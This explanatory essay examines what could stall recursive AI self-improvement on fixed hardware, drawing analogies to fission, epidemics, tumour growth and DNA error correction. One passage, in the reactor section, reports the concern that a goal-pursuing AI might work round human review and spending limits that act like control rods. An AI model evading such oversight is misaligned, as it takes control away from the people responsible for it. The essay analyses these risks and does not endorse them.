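# What could limit recursive self-improvement on fixed hardware: resources, exhaustion or error correction

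## What is the self-improvement loop, and what does fixed hardware leave free to change?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. In artificial intelligence, the term usually means that an AI system helps to design, train or run its successor, which then helps with the system after that. People may still do some or even most of the work. The idea is as old as the field, since the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference on artificial intelligence listed self-improvement among seven topics for study. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reported that every attempt to build a self-improving program had failed, and that even the most promising ones had stopped improving.

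AI companies have since used AI systems to help develop AI, but they have also bought far more computers, so it is hard to tell how much the loop could do alone. If their hardware stayed fixed, the loop might continue through better software, or it might stall for any of several quite different reasons.

### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the self-improvement loop its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

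The conclusion needs a premise that Good left unstated in that passage, which is that each machine must design a successor that is better at design than itself, by enough to keep the series going. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's name for this premise, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that it can design. If the gains instead halve at every step, the series continues forever but the total gain never exceeds twice the first. Hall drew a related distinction between reproduction and improvement, since a system that can build its equal has not thereby shown whether it can build something better.

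*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) restates the premise in terms that one could in principle measure. A system shows "recursive gain" if the successor it helps build needs less effort to make the next improvement of similar size, or makes a larger improvement with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires these gains to continue along a sequence of systems, so a program that finds a hundred improvements without getting better at finding them does not qualify.

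### Once round the loop

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) reduces the loop to a program, a mechanism that proposes updates to it, and a gate that accepts or rejects each update. In practice there is also a building step, because most changes to an AI system need a training run, or at least a trial run, before anyone can judge them.

Autoresearch, a small program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, shows the steps on one graphics processor. According to the guide *karpathy/autoresearch*, an AI agent first edits the code that trains a small language model, for instance by changing the model's architecture or the batch size. It then trains the model for exactly five minutes and measures how well the result predicts text held back from training. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it reverts the change and tries something else. This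 check is the acceptance test. The agent runs about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred overnight.

The agent improves a different model from the one that drives it, so the hundredth proposal comes from the same agent as the first, though from a better starting point. The loop closes only when the improved version starts making the proposals.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that did close the loop, though only narrowly, by speeding up the training of the model it runs on. AlphaEvolve uses Google's Gemini models to propose programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best. It found a faster way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which sped up one kernel (a small program that does a heavy piece of arithmetic on the chip) by 23% and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. That saving brings the next Gemini slightly sooner, but it does not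 by itself make that Gemini better at finding kernels.

The multiplication number is one of two quantities that describe how such a loop behaves over many turns. It is the average number of new events that one event causes, whether the events are fissions in a reactor, infections in an epidemic or improvements to an AI system. Suppose that people make 100 improvements and that each leads on average to 0.8 more of comparable size. The next rounds bring 80, 64 and 51, and the total, including the first 100, levels off at about 500. If the multiplication number is 1.2, the rounds bring 120, 144 and 173, and they keep growing as long as it stays at 1.2. Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to introduce the idea, but added that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he was not arguing by analogy.

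A high multiplication number is not the same as fast progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the number as a balance between how much each gain raises later research productivity and how much harder the next gain becomes. In that model, a laboratory with plenty of staff and machines can advance quickly while its number is below 1, and a loop that has just passed 1 can look like ordinary progress for some time.

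The generation time is how long one full turn takes. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) takes the term from population growth, disease and nuclear chain reactions. Its rough examples for AI are seconds to revise the program around a model, months to design better pretraining (the long first stage of training), and decades to develop a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology. At the same multiplication number, ten turns take less than an hour if each lasts five minutes, but two and a half years if each lasts three months.

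### What can change on the same machines

Fixed hardware means that the number and kind of machines stay constant. Their peak operations per second, memory capacity and the speed of the connections between chips therefore stay constant too. Everything the machines store or run can change.

On fixed hardware, the system can still change its code, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), its training methods and its data, including data it generates itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, adds the harness, meaning everything around a model that turns it into an agent: its instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules. The survey singles out the harness because an agent can read and edit its own harness directly, which makes this the most literal case of a system rewriting itself. The evaluator, which scores the candidate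 changes, can also change.

The division of computation between tasks can also change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between computation used for experiments, for training and for inference, which here means running existing models to do research. Any of the three can become the bottleneck if the others cannot substitute for it. For example, a thousand AI researchers would make little progress if no machines were left for their experiments.

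Fixed hardware rules out any step of the loop that requires manufacturing new chips. Forethought lists six forms that the loop could take, and two of them, better tools for making chips and better chip designs, are unavailable here. AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, which is an improvement possible on fixed hardware. It also simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future Google chip, but using that circuit requires making the new chip.

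*From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that a digital system can copy both its program and its memory perfectly, so it can multiply its workforce in a way that no human team can. But if the machines are already fully used, a second copy takes its operations from the first, and the only way to make room is to do the same work with fewer operations.

In July 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that GPT‑5.6 Sol, then its flagship model, had rewritten the kernels that run it in production (*How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency*, 2026). Together with its other kernel work, this cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. If cost is proportional to machine time, the same machines can now do a quarter more work (1/0.8 = 1.25). The model also ran hundreds of experiments on its draft model, a smaller model that guesses the next few words for the large one to check, and this made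 text generation over 15% more efficient.

Freed computation can be used for the next round of experiments, but it doesn't have to be. One day later, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced that the company was passing the gains on to customers, with price cuts of 80% and 20% on two smaller models and a faster mode for Sol. It also places Sol's contribution "within a human-led process". A faster kernel lets the model make more attempts per hour, but it doesn't make any single attempt cleverer.

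### Where the "self" ends

The phrase "human-led process" raises the question of what is improving itself. Sol rewrote its kernels, but people chose the goal and built the systems around it. In November, Salvaggio (2026) asked in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* what exactly the "self" in the term is. Salvaggio starts from a line in the survey by Chen and colleagues, that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". On this view, each loop is only as good as the signal someone has installed for a particular task, and a fully enclosed loop degenerates, as sound does when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker.

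The microphone is an analogy rather than a measurement, and it conflates a loop that has no people in it with one that receives no information from outside. A loop without people can still receive outside information. When an agent times its new kernel on a real chip, the measured time shows whether the kernel is faster, whatever the agent expected. Evidence that the system does not produce itself is called an external signal. Proof checkers, experiments and the rules of a game also provide it. Salvaggio's worry applies most strongly when a model's own judgment is the only test of its work.

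Several authors define the self-improving system as much more than a single program. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats recursive improvement as a process that can involve AI agents, people, automated evaluators and infrastructure together, and says that anyone who claims to observe it should specify how much the people do and where. Burtsev likewise treats it as a property of a whole research system. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes such a system at the company. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, while people still decided which problems mattered and which results to trust.

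Whether the loop grows can depend on where its boundary is drawn. If an improvement at either of two laboratories leads on average to 0.6 further improvements at the same laboratory and 0.6 at the other, each laboratory alone has a multiplication number of 0.6, and its progress would die away. The two together have a multiplication number of 1.2, so their combined progress would grow. Burtsev proves the general version for any number of laboratories, in the simple case without delays. Forethought considers a narrower loop, in which a fixed model keeps redesigning its own harness, and doubts that it would get far because the harness is a small part of what makes a good AI researcher.

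If the boundary of the loop is drawn widely, the loop also depends on resources other than computation. Anthropic expects that if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it, human review will become the bottleneck. A company's progress could then stall while it still had unused computing capacity, and the stall would not be evidence of a hardware limit.

### Three things that could stall it

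Limits on a process come in two forms. A flow limit caps how much the process can use per unit of time, and a stock limit caps a total that the process uses up.

Computation is a flow, whereas a fuel such as uranium is a stock that is used up as its atoms split. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations this second can perform another quadrillion in the next, but the operations an idle chip could have performed can't be saved for later. Running a chip does consume electricity, which is also a flow, and chips wear out, but on fixed hardware an identical chip replaces a dead one.

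A limited supply of computation, the first candidate bound, slows the loop but does not end it. Machines that can run 1,000 experiments a day will run 365,000 every year. But if each improvement takes twice as many experiments as the one before, and the first takes a day, the eleventh takes 1,024 days. Improvement then continues, but too slowly to matter in practice. Growth models of AI research differ on how steeply the number of experiments needed per improvement rises.

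A process ends through exhaustion when it has used up a stock, or damaged a host, that it depends on. For this loop, the obvious stock is the improvements still to be found. Nobody can keep making the same kernel 20% more efficient indefinitely. Forethought's list of ceilings includes training data that lack information about many domains and the best performance any neural network could achieve with a given amount of computation, which may be far below what some other design could achieve. Unlike a stock of uranium, this stock can grow when someone makes a discovery. In Burtsev's model, a new architecture or a scientific advance can extend the frontier and restart a loop that had died down.

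The last possible limit is a failure to correct errors, that is, to detect mistakes and undo them before they pass to the next version. An acceptance test may reject a good change, which wastes a turn of the loop. It may also accept a bad one, and the fault then becomes part of the system that proposes, and perhaps judges, later changes. In a retrospective check, Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. When a loop fails this way, changes may keep passing the test at a steady rate while the system gets no better or gets worse.

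Extra machines would relieve a shortage of computation, but they would do little for a loop that has run out of improvements. If the loop cannot detect its mistakes, they might only produce more of them, unless the extra computation went into better tests. On fixed hardware, each additional test leaves less computation for finding the next change.

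## Why do chain reactions, epidemics and tumours stop?

Nuclear chain reactions, epidemics and tumours all grow because each event causes more events of the same kind, and they all stop. A bomb's core blows itself apart, an epidemic runs short of people to infect, and a tumour outgrows its blood supply or kills its host. Scientists understand these endings far better than they understand progress in AI research, so the three processes are useful examples of flow limits, stock limits and exhaustion. Comparing them with self-improvement can suggest ways it might stall, but cannot show which of these will happen.

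### How a chain reaction grows

When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the fission releases energy and an average of about 2.6 new neutrons (Reed 2017, *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer*). Some of these neutrons escape through the surface of the material, some are absorbed by nuclei that do not split, and the rest cause new fissions. The multiplication number of a chain reaction, which physicists write as k, is the average number of new fissions that one fission causes. If one generation contains N fissions, the next contains kN, and the generation n steps later contains kⁿN.

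When k is 2, one fission leads to 1,024 fissions in the tenth generation after it and about a million in the twentieth. The seventy-ninth generation alone splits about 6 × 10²³ nuclei, or 235 grams of uranium. A generation in a bomb lasts about ten nanoseconds (billionths of a second), so all 79 take less than a microsecond.

When k is below 1, one fission leads on average to a total of 1/(1 − k) fissions, counting itself, or 100 when k is 0.99. Some uranium nuclei split spontaneously, so a pile of uranium always has a few stray neutrons to multiply. As long as k stays below 1, the number of neutrons settles at a steady level.

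Enrico Fermi's team observed a chain reaction on both sides of the threshold on 2 December 1942, when it started the first nuclear reactor at the University of Chicago. The reactor was a pile of uranium and graphite with movable neutron-absorbing rods. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky describes how the neutron count rose and then levelled off each time Fermi had a rod pulled out a little further. After the last pull, k reached 1.0006 and the count doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, which multiplied it by about 16,000. If k had stopped at 0.9994, just as far below 1, the pile would have multiplied its stray neutrons by about 1,700 and then held steady.

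### Why a bomb stops with most of its fuel unspent

The first fissions in a bomb heat the core, which makes it expand. As its nuclei move apart, more neutrons escape without hitting one. Reed explains that a core's ability to sustain the reaction depends on its radius multiplied by its density. If the radius grows by 10%, the density falls by about 25%, so the product falls by about 17%. The smallest mass that can sustain a chain reaction is called the critical mass. For a core with twice the critical mass of uranium-235, an expansion of only about one centimetre brings k back below 1.

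The bomb explodes anyway because nearly all the energy comes from the last few generations. When k is 2, each generation contains about as many fissions as all the earlier ones together. In Reed's rough calculation for a core the size of the Hiroshima bomb's, the first 66 generations release less energy than a ton of TNT, but that is enough to drive the core outwards at a centimetre per microsecond. Fifteen more doublings would multiply the energy by about 33,000 and take only 0.15 microseconds. The size of the explosion depends on how many late generations the core can complete before it spreads too far.

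Neither atomic bomb dropped in 1945 used much of its fuel. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium, about 51 of them uranium-235, and less than one kilogram split. Reed puts its efficiency at about 2%. In the Nagasaki bomb, explosives squeezed a plutonium core to a higher density, and about 15% of the plutonium split. *An elementary method to determine the critical mass of a sphere* (2025) derives this percentage for a core of 6.3 kilograms, or about 26 moles. About four moles split, each releasing about 4 kilotons of energy. Reed's figures fit this result, since the bomb released about 20 kilotons and an estimated fifth of that came from outside the core, which leaves about 16 kilotons from the core itself.

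That fifth came from the tamper, a heavy shell that reflected escaping neutrons back into the plutonium. Part of it was ordinary uranium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction of its own, but very fast neutrons from the core split some of its nuclei. The designers of a later American bomb, tested as Castle Bravo, expected the lithium-7 in its fuel to contribute nothing, according to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The lithium-7 reacted, and the explosion was far larger than they had predicted. Estimates of the improvements left for an AI system to find could be too low in the same way, because one discovery can make a previously useless method worthwhile.

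The bomb stops because the reaction destroys the arrangement that kept k above 1. For self-improvement, the equivalent arrangement includes code that the system can still modify and an organisation willing to keep running it. Hasty changes could break the code or end the organisation's support while many possible improvements remained. Unlike an exploded core, broken code can be restored from an earlier version, provided somebody notices the damage and still has a sound copy. Restoring the code does not restore the organisation's trust in the system.

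A process that stops early can still grow enormously first. In an invented dialogue in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, one character argues that stacking up uranium must be safe because every self-reinforcing process reaches a limit. The other replies that the limit need not be low. Hiroshima supports the reply, since the chain reaction there destroyed a city using only about 2% of its fuel.

### How a reactor holds steady

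A reactor running at constant power keeps k at 1, so that each fission leads on average to exactly one more. The reactor would be almost impossible to control if all the neutrons appeared at once. But about 0.6% appear later, some after seconds and some after more than a minute, when the fragments of split nuclei decay. Physicists call these delayed neutrons and the others prompt neutrons.

The Chicago pile depended on this small delayed share. Its k was 1.0006 counting all neutrons, but Yudkowsky calculates in the 2013 report that it was only 0.9946 for the prompt neutrons. These could not sustain the reaction alone, so the pile's output could grow no faster than the delayed neutrons arrived. If prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Doubling takes about 1,155 generations at that k either way, so the delayed neutrons lengthened the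 average generation from about a ten-thousandth of a second to about a tenth. If k rises only about 0.65% above 1, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction without the delayed ones, and output may climb faster than any operator can respond.

Temperature can also steady a reactor. In most power reactors, water slows the neutrons down, which makes them more likely to split uranium-235. When the reactor overheats, the water expands and slows fewer of them, so k falls. Uranium-238 also absorbs more neutrons when it is hot. Both effects work even if nobody notices a problem, but they depend on the reactor's design. In the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, steam bubbles in the cooling water raised k, so overheating made the reaction stronger.

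Control rods let operators set k from outside. The further in a rod is pushed, the more neutrons it absorbs and the fewer are left to cause fissions. As the fuel ages, it contains less uranium-235 and more waste that absorbs neutrons, so operators have to compensate to keep k at 1. Eventually they can't, and they replace the fuel even though it still contains many nuclei that could split.

In AI, new chips can be compared to delayed neutrons. Yudkowsky's 2013 report describes an AI system as "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories. Fixing the hardware removes the contribution from new chips. Suppose that each improvement leads on average to 0.9 more through software and 0.2 more through better chips. The multiplication number is then 1.1 and the process grows, but on fixed hardware the number falls to 0.9 and progress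 dies away. The comparison is loose, because the delayed share of neutrons is a measured constant, while the share of AI progress that depends on new chips can change.

Human review and spending limits could act like control rods, and if each improvement took more resources than the last, that would act like temperature feedback. But the 2013 report also notes that an AI system pursuing a goal, unlike uranium, might look for a way round whatever was slowing it down. Uranium bricks do not push a control rod back out or rearrange themselves so that it absorbs fewer neutrons.

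### Why epidemics leave some people uninfected

Epidemiologists write R0 for the average number of people whom one infected person infects when everybody else is still susceptible. It is the multiplication number at the start of an epidemic. The standard model of what happens next is the SIR model, which goes back to work that William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927. It divides the population into three fractions: S for people who are still susceptible, I for people who are infected, and R for people who have recovered and cannot catch the disease again. The fractions change as follows:

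dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the rate at which one infected person would infect others in a fully susceptible population, and γ is the rate of recovery. An infection lasts 1/γ on average, so R0 = β/γ. Later in the epidemic, some of the people an infected person meets have already had the disease, and the multiplication number falls to R0 × S. It drops below 1 when S falls below 1/R0. The number of people infected at one time therefore stops growing once a fraction 1 − 1/R0 of the population has caught the disease.

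The epidemic does not end at this point, because many people are still infected and can infect others. The model also gives the final total. Dividing the equation for dS/dt by the equation for dR/dt gives dS/dR = −R0 S, so in a population that was almost entirely susceptible at the start, S = exp(−R0 R). At the end nobody is infected. If z is the fraction of the population that ever caught the disease, then R = z and S = 1 − z, which gives the final-size equation:

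z = 1 − exp(−R0 z)

If R0 is 2, the number of infected people peaks when 50% of the population has caught the disease. At that point about 35% have recovered and 15% are still infected. Those 15%, and the people they go on to infect, pass the disease to another 30% of the population before it dies out, so about 20% never catch it.

| R0 | Share who have caught it when growth turns | Share who have caught it in the end |
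|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% |

In self-improvement, susceptible people correspond to improvements not yet made, and recovered people to improvements already in use. An epidemic can end while many people are still susceptible, because each infected person meets too few of them before recovering. Likewise, a system could stop improving while good changes were still available, if its search found too few of them to keep the process going. As in an epidemic, progress can also continue for some time after the multiplication number falls below 1, because projects already under way finish and lead to a few more.

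The final-size equation contains R0 but no measure of speed. If the transmission rate β and the recovery rate γ both double, the epidemic runs twice as fast and infects the same share of the population. Similarly, if faster computers shortened every step of self-improvement and changed nothing else, the loop would reach the same final level sooner. But faster computers might also make new kinds of experiment possible, which would add to the stock of possible improvements.

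The SIR model assumes that everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else. In real populations, people with many contacts tend to catch a disease early, and its spread can slow sooner than the model predicts because the people not yet infected have fewer contacts. AI developers may face a similar slowdown if they find the easiest improvements first. People also change their behaviour during an epidemic, for instance by staying at home, so infections can fall long before the disease has run out of people to infect.

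The comparison is weakest on the size of the stock. Nobody can count the improvements that remain to be found in an AI system the way a health department can count the people in a city. A discovery can also add to the stock, as it does in Burtsev's model, whereas an infection uses up one susceptible person without creating another. The closest match in epidemiology is a population with births. Before vaccination, measles could persist in large cities because enough children were born to replace those who had become immune, and over the long run each case led to about one more.

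### Why tumours slow down, and how some outlive their hosts

Tumours often grow quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A common description of this slowdown is the Gompertz curve, which the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz devised in 1825 to describe human death rates. In 1964 Anna Laird showed that it also fitted the growth of tumours in mice, rats and rabbits. In exponential growth, the number of cells increases by the same percentage every day. In Gompertz growth, the percentage itself shrinks exponentially. If a tumour starts with N0 cells and an initial growth rate a, and that rate decays at a rate b, the number of cells at time t is:

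N(t) = N0 exp[(a/b)(1 − exp(−bt))]

The tumour approaches a final size of N0 exp(a/b), where N0 is its starting size, a is its initial growth rate and b is the rate at which that growth rate decays. Suppose a tumour of one million cells starts at a rate that would double it every five days, and its growth rate halves every 50 days. Then a/b is 10, and the final size is about 22,000 times the starting size, or 22 billion cells. The tumour takes about 193 days to reach half its final size. At its initial growth rate, it would have reached that size in 67 days and continued to grow.

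The Gompertz curve describes the slowdown without explaining it. Poor blood supply, crowding and a rising rate of cell death could all produce a similar shape. Researchers can also rarely observe an untreated human tumour throughout its growth. A slowdown in AI progress would be just as hard to interpret from the curve alone, because a shortage of computation and a shortage of remaining improvements could produce the same shape.

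A tumour can stop growing because it lacks a blood supply, a cause that researchers can isolate. In 1971 the surgeon Judah Folkman proposed that a solid tumour cannot grow beyond a few millimetres unless it attracts new blood vessels. Oxygen travels only a fraction of a millimetre through tissue before the cells along the way use it up. A tumour without vessels has to take in oxygen and nutrients through its surface. When its diameter doubles, its surface grows fourfold but its volume grows eightfold, so each cell gets half as much. Eventually cells in the middle die as fast as new ones form near the edge, and the tumour stays the same size. In experiments on rabbits' eyes, Folkman's group found that tumours floating in the fluid at the front of the eye stayed tiny, while tumours placed on the iris, which has blood vessels, grew to thousands of times their original volume.

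This is a flow limit, and it resembles a fixed supply of computation more closely than the limits in fission or the SIR model do. Oxygen keeps reaching the small tumour and its cells keep dividing, but the supply can support only so many cells at one time. Many tumours escape this limit by releasing chemical signals that make nearby blood vessels grow towards them. The equivalent for an AI system is to acquire more machines, which fixed hardware rules out. Drugs that block the tumour's signals slow some cancers, but tumours often get blood in other ways, for example by growing along existing vessels.

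The other way to get round a flow limit is to need less of the resource. Some tumour cells survive on less oxygen than normal cells do, but a cell cannot cut its needs very far. Software can sometimes cut the computation it needs by much more, so a fixed supply of computation limits software less tightly than a fixed supply of oxygen limits a tumour, at least until the efficiency gains run out.

A tumour that does get a blood supply may grow until it kills its host, and then it usually dies too. It stops growing because it has damaged something it depends on, even though plenty of nutrients remain. For an AI system, the host includes the machines, the electricity and the company that pays for both. A system that caused a serious accident or cost more than it earned might lose its host too.

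A few cancers have escaped this fate by spreading from one animal to another as living cells. Canine transmissible venereal tumour, which dogs pass on mainly by mating, began in a single animal thousands of years ago. Every such tumour today descends from that animal's cells, which have survived despite a huge number of mutations, some of them probably harmful. The tumour rarely kills a healthy dog, whose immune system often destroys it after a few months, but by then its cells may have reached another dog.

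Tasmanian devils have two transmissible facial cancers, which spread when the animals bite each other. The older one, first observed in 1996, usually kills a devil within about a year and has greatly reduced the wild population. Early models suggested that it might drive the species extinct, and so die out itself. But Patton and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that the average number of devils infected by each diseased devil had fallen from about 3.5 near the start of the epidemic to about one. Each tumour still stops growing when its host dies, but the cancer's cell line survives if at least one cell has already reached another devil.

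AI progress can likewise continue after each individual system has stopped improving. A company may retire a model, but its successor can use the faster code and better training methods that the model helped to find. Unlike a tumour cell that reaches a second dog and gains a new body to live on, however, a successor on fixed hardware has to run on the machines its predecessor used.

### From more copies to better systems

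In 1950, Alan Turing compared minds with nuclear reactors. He suggested that in most minds an idea from outside produces less than one idea in reply, but that a few minds are "super-critical" and respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made to do the same. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky applied the comparison to self-improvement, using the Chicago pile to argue that a very regular process can still change its behaviour abruptly. Someone who knew nothing about neutrons might not have expected the pile's 57th layer to make much more difference than the 56th. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls this a threshold effect and states that nobody knows how far AI is from such a threshold.

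The fission comparison may help to explain how one system could suddenly start improving itself, but Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, warns against using it to predict that AI as a whole will advance in one leap. Nuclear weapons were a sudden advance in explosives. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. That jump came mainly from switching from chemical to nuclear energy, not from the threshold in a pile, and Grace sees no obvious counterpart to this switch in AI.

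The main weakness of the comparison, which Yudkowsky also notes in his 2008 essay, is that a chain reaction repeats the same event, while a programmer cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Yudkowsky still thinks it makes sense to ask for an average multiplication number for the process as a whole. But improvements vary enormously in size, so the answer depends on how one counts them.

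Fission, infection and tumour growth mainly make more copies of the same thing. The last neutron in a chain reaction is no better at splitting uranium than the first. The multiplication number, k, depends on the material and its arrangement, which the neutrons affect only by heating, damaging or using up the core. In self-improvement, each event may change k directly by making the system a better or worse researcher. Suppose a loop starts with 100 improvements and a k of 0.9, and each round raises k by 0.02. The number of improvements per round falls to about 73, holds steady for one round, and then grows. If k instead starts at 1.1 and falls by 0.02 each round, because the remaining improvements are harder to find, the number per round rises to about 134 and then shrinks. In both cases, extrapolating from the first few rounds would predict the wrong outcome.

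Some improvements could change the number much more abruptly. Yudkowsky defines an insight as a piece of knowledge that reduces the work needed to solve a range of problems, and gives calculus as an example. Insights do not repeat like fissions, since Newton could not apply the same trick again to get a calculus twice as powerful. The 2013 report also describes the opposite possibility, that the returns to thinking are so poor that self-improvement dies out. If w units of work add only log(w) to a system's capacity for work, reinvesting that gain raises it to log(w + log(w)), and so on. Starting with 1,000 units and using natural logarithms, the gain is 6.908 at first, 6.915 after one reinvestment and still 6.915 after the next, so almost all of it comes from the original work.

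Viruses and tumour cells are partial exceptions to the rule about copies, because they mutate and natural selection favours the variants that spread best. But selection works without foresight, so a tumour cell that divides faster will tend to leave more descendants in the short run even if it kills the host sooner. An AI system, or the people running it, could in principle notice that one kind of improvement was running out and switch to another. This gives self-improvement a way to avoid exhaustion that the other processes lack, if they correctly identify what is running out.

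Turchin (2018) objects to the fission comparison on different grounds in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*. Neutrons produce more neutrons, but intelligence, as an IQ test or a chess rating records it, is a measure of performance and cannot increase itself. Taken literally, this does not refute the comparison, because the work is done by the system that earned the score. It is harder to answer Turchin's practical point that someone has to test every new version to find out whether it is better, which makes self-improvement slower than the comparison suggests.

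In Turchin's example, a chess programmer estimated that confirming a 1% improvement takes more than 10,000 games between the old and new versions, or about a day on a home computer. A typical result might be 5,050 wins to 4,950. Even this is rather weak evidence, because if no game ends in a draw, the new version would lead by at least that much about one time in six even if the two programs were equally good. Random variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of games, so detecting an improvement half as large with the same confidence takes four times as many. If later improvements get smaller, the number of games needed to test them rises quickly.

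Turchin also expects testing to become harder as systems grow more complex, because the number of states in which a fault could hide grows exponentially with the number of variables. A developer whose testing does not keep pace will miss more bugs with each version. This argument assumes that every combination of variables needs its own test, but good engineers can often avoid this by separating a program into parts. Turchin still expects that many small gains at different levels, from hardware to learning, could add up to a mild form of superintelligence.

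A chain reaction doesn't need acceptance tests, because a neutron either splits a nucleus or doesn't, and a fission in the fiftieth generation releases as much energy as one in the first. The simple equations for fission, epidemics and tumour growth have no term for a faulty copy, so they can't represent the harmful changes that an acceptance test can let through.

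## How do cells keep copying errors low, and what happens when they cannot?

Dividing cells have to handle faulty copies, which the equations for fission, epidemics and tumour growth leave out. A cell copies all its DNA before it divides, and it passes on any mistake it fails to correct to its descendants. Biologists can switch off a cell's repair systems one at a time, count the mistakes that get through and see whether the cells survive. This makes cells the best-measured example of error correction in something that copies itself.

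### How a cell copies its DNA

DNA consists of two strands, each a chain of four kinds of chemical unit called bases. The base A pairs with T on the opposite strand, and C pairs with G. To copy the molecule, the cell separates the strands, and an enzyme called DNA polymerase builds a new partner strand along each, one base at a time.

Choosing the right base is the first stage. According to *Fidelity in Archaeal Information Processing*, the energy difference between right and wrong pairs can only explain an error rate of about 1 in 100. The polymerase does much better because it also responds to the pair's shape. Bębenek and Ziuzia-Graczyk (2018), in *Fidelity of DNA replication*, describe how part of the enzyme closes around each new pair. The enzyme then joins the new base to the chain, but this reaction is slower when the pair is wrong because a wrong pair fits badly.

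If a wrong base joins the chain, the polymerase can still remove it by proofreading. The end of the new strand peels away from the old one and moves to a second active site, three or four nanometres from the first, which cuts off the last base. The strand then moves back and copying resumes.

Mismatch repair corrects errors that the polymerase leaves behind. A protein called MutS binds to the mismatched pair and recruits another, MutL, and the cell then cuts out part of the new strand and rebuilds it. The mismatch alone does not show which base is wrong, so the cell has to identify the new strand, where the copying error is. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* does this using chemical marks that the old strand carries and the new one still lacks. Most other bacteria, and all plants and animals, lack this system, and biologists do not yet know how their repair proteins find the new strand.

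In *The mutational landscape of Bacillus subtilis conditional hypermutators*, Tanneur, Dervyn and colleagues (2025) measured what each stage contributes in a common soil bacterium. They disabled proofreading, mismatch repair or both, let the bacteria multiply for hundreds or thousands of generations, and sequenced the genomes, which are about 4.2 million base pairs long, to count the changes.

| Stages at work | Errors per base pair per generation | Errors per copy of the genome |
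|---|---|---|
| Base selection only | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 |
| Base selection and proofreading | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 14 copies |
| All three | 2–3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 1 in 1,000 copies |

The last row relies on earlier experiments with closely related strains, because Tanneur's unmodified bacteria picked up only one substitution in 3,790 generations. How much each stage contributes varies by species. In *E. coli*, losing mismatch repair raises the mutation rate about 120-fold and losing proofreading raises it about 4,000-fold (Jago, Green and colleagues, 2026, *Extended sequence context shapes mutational bias in Escherichia coli*). Another bacterium, *Mycobacterium smegmatis*, has no mismatch repair and seems to make up for it at other stages (*The Rate and Spectrum of Spontaneous Mutations in Mycobacterium smegmatis*).

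The stages also depend on each other. In Tanneur's bacteria, mismatch repair removed about 98% of errors when proofreading was working, but only about 90% when proofreading was not. The share of errors that escaped repair therefore rose fivefold, while the number of errors reaching repair also increased. Tanneur and colleagues attribute the lower repair rate to saturation: the repair system received more mismatches than it could process. In *E. coli*, making the cells produce more repair proteins restored the lost accuracy, which supports this explanation.

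Error correction can thus be limited by how many changes it can check in a given time. If an AI system proposes changes faster than its tests or reviewers can handle them, a larger share of the bad ones may get through, even though the tests and reviewers are as good as before. The share of faults they caught at the old rate would then overstate the share they catch at the new one.

### How a second check can square the error rate

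Many enzymes have to pick one molecule out of several that are nearly identical. Often the only usable difference is that the wrong molecule falls off the enzyme sooner. If that difference gives an error fraction f, the enzyme can still achieve a lower one. The physicist John Hopfield showed how in *Kinetic Proofreading* (1974), and the biologist Jacques Ninio independently proposed a mathematically equivalent scheme in 1975.

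In Hopfield's scheme, right and wrong molecules bind to the enzyme equally often, but the wrong ones soon fall off, leaving only a fraction f as many wrong molecules bound as right ones. The enzyme then uses chemical energy, usually from a fuel molecule called ATP, to convert whatever is bound into an activated form. The activated molecule can still fall off before the enzyme finishes its work, and the wrong ones are again much more likely to do so. This second check lets through only a fraction f of the remaining wrong molecules, so the final error fraction is about f². If f is 1 in 100, the final error fraction is about 1 in 10,000.

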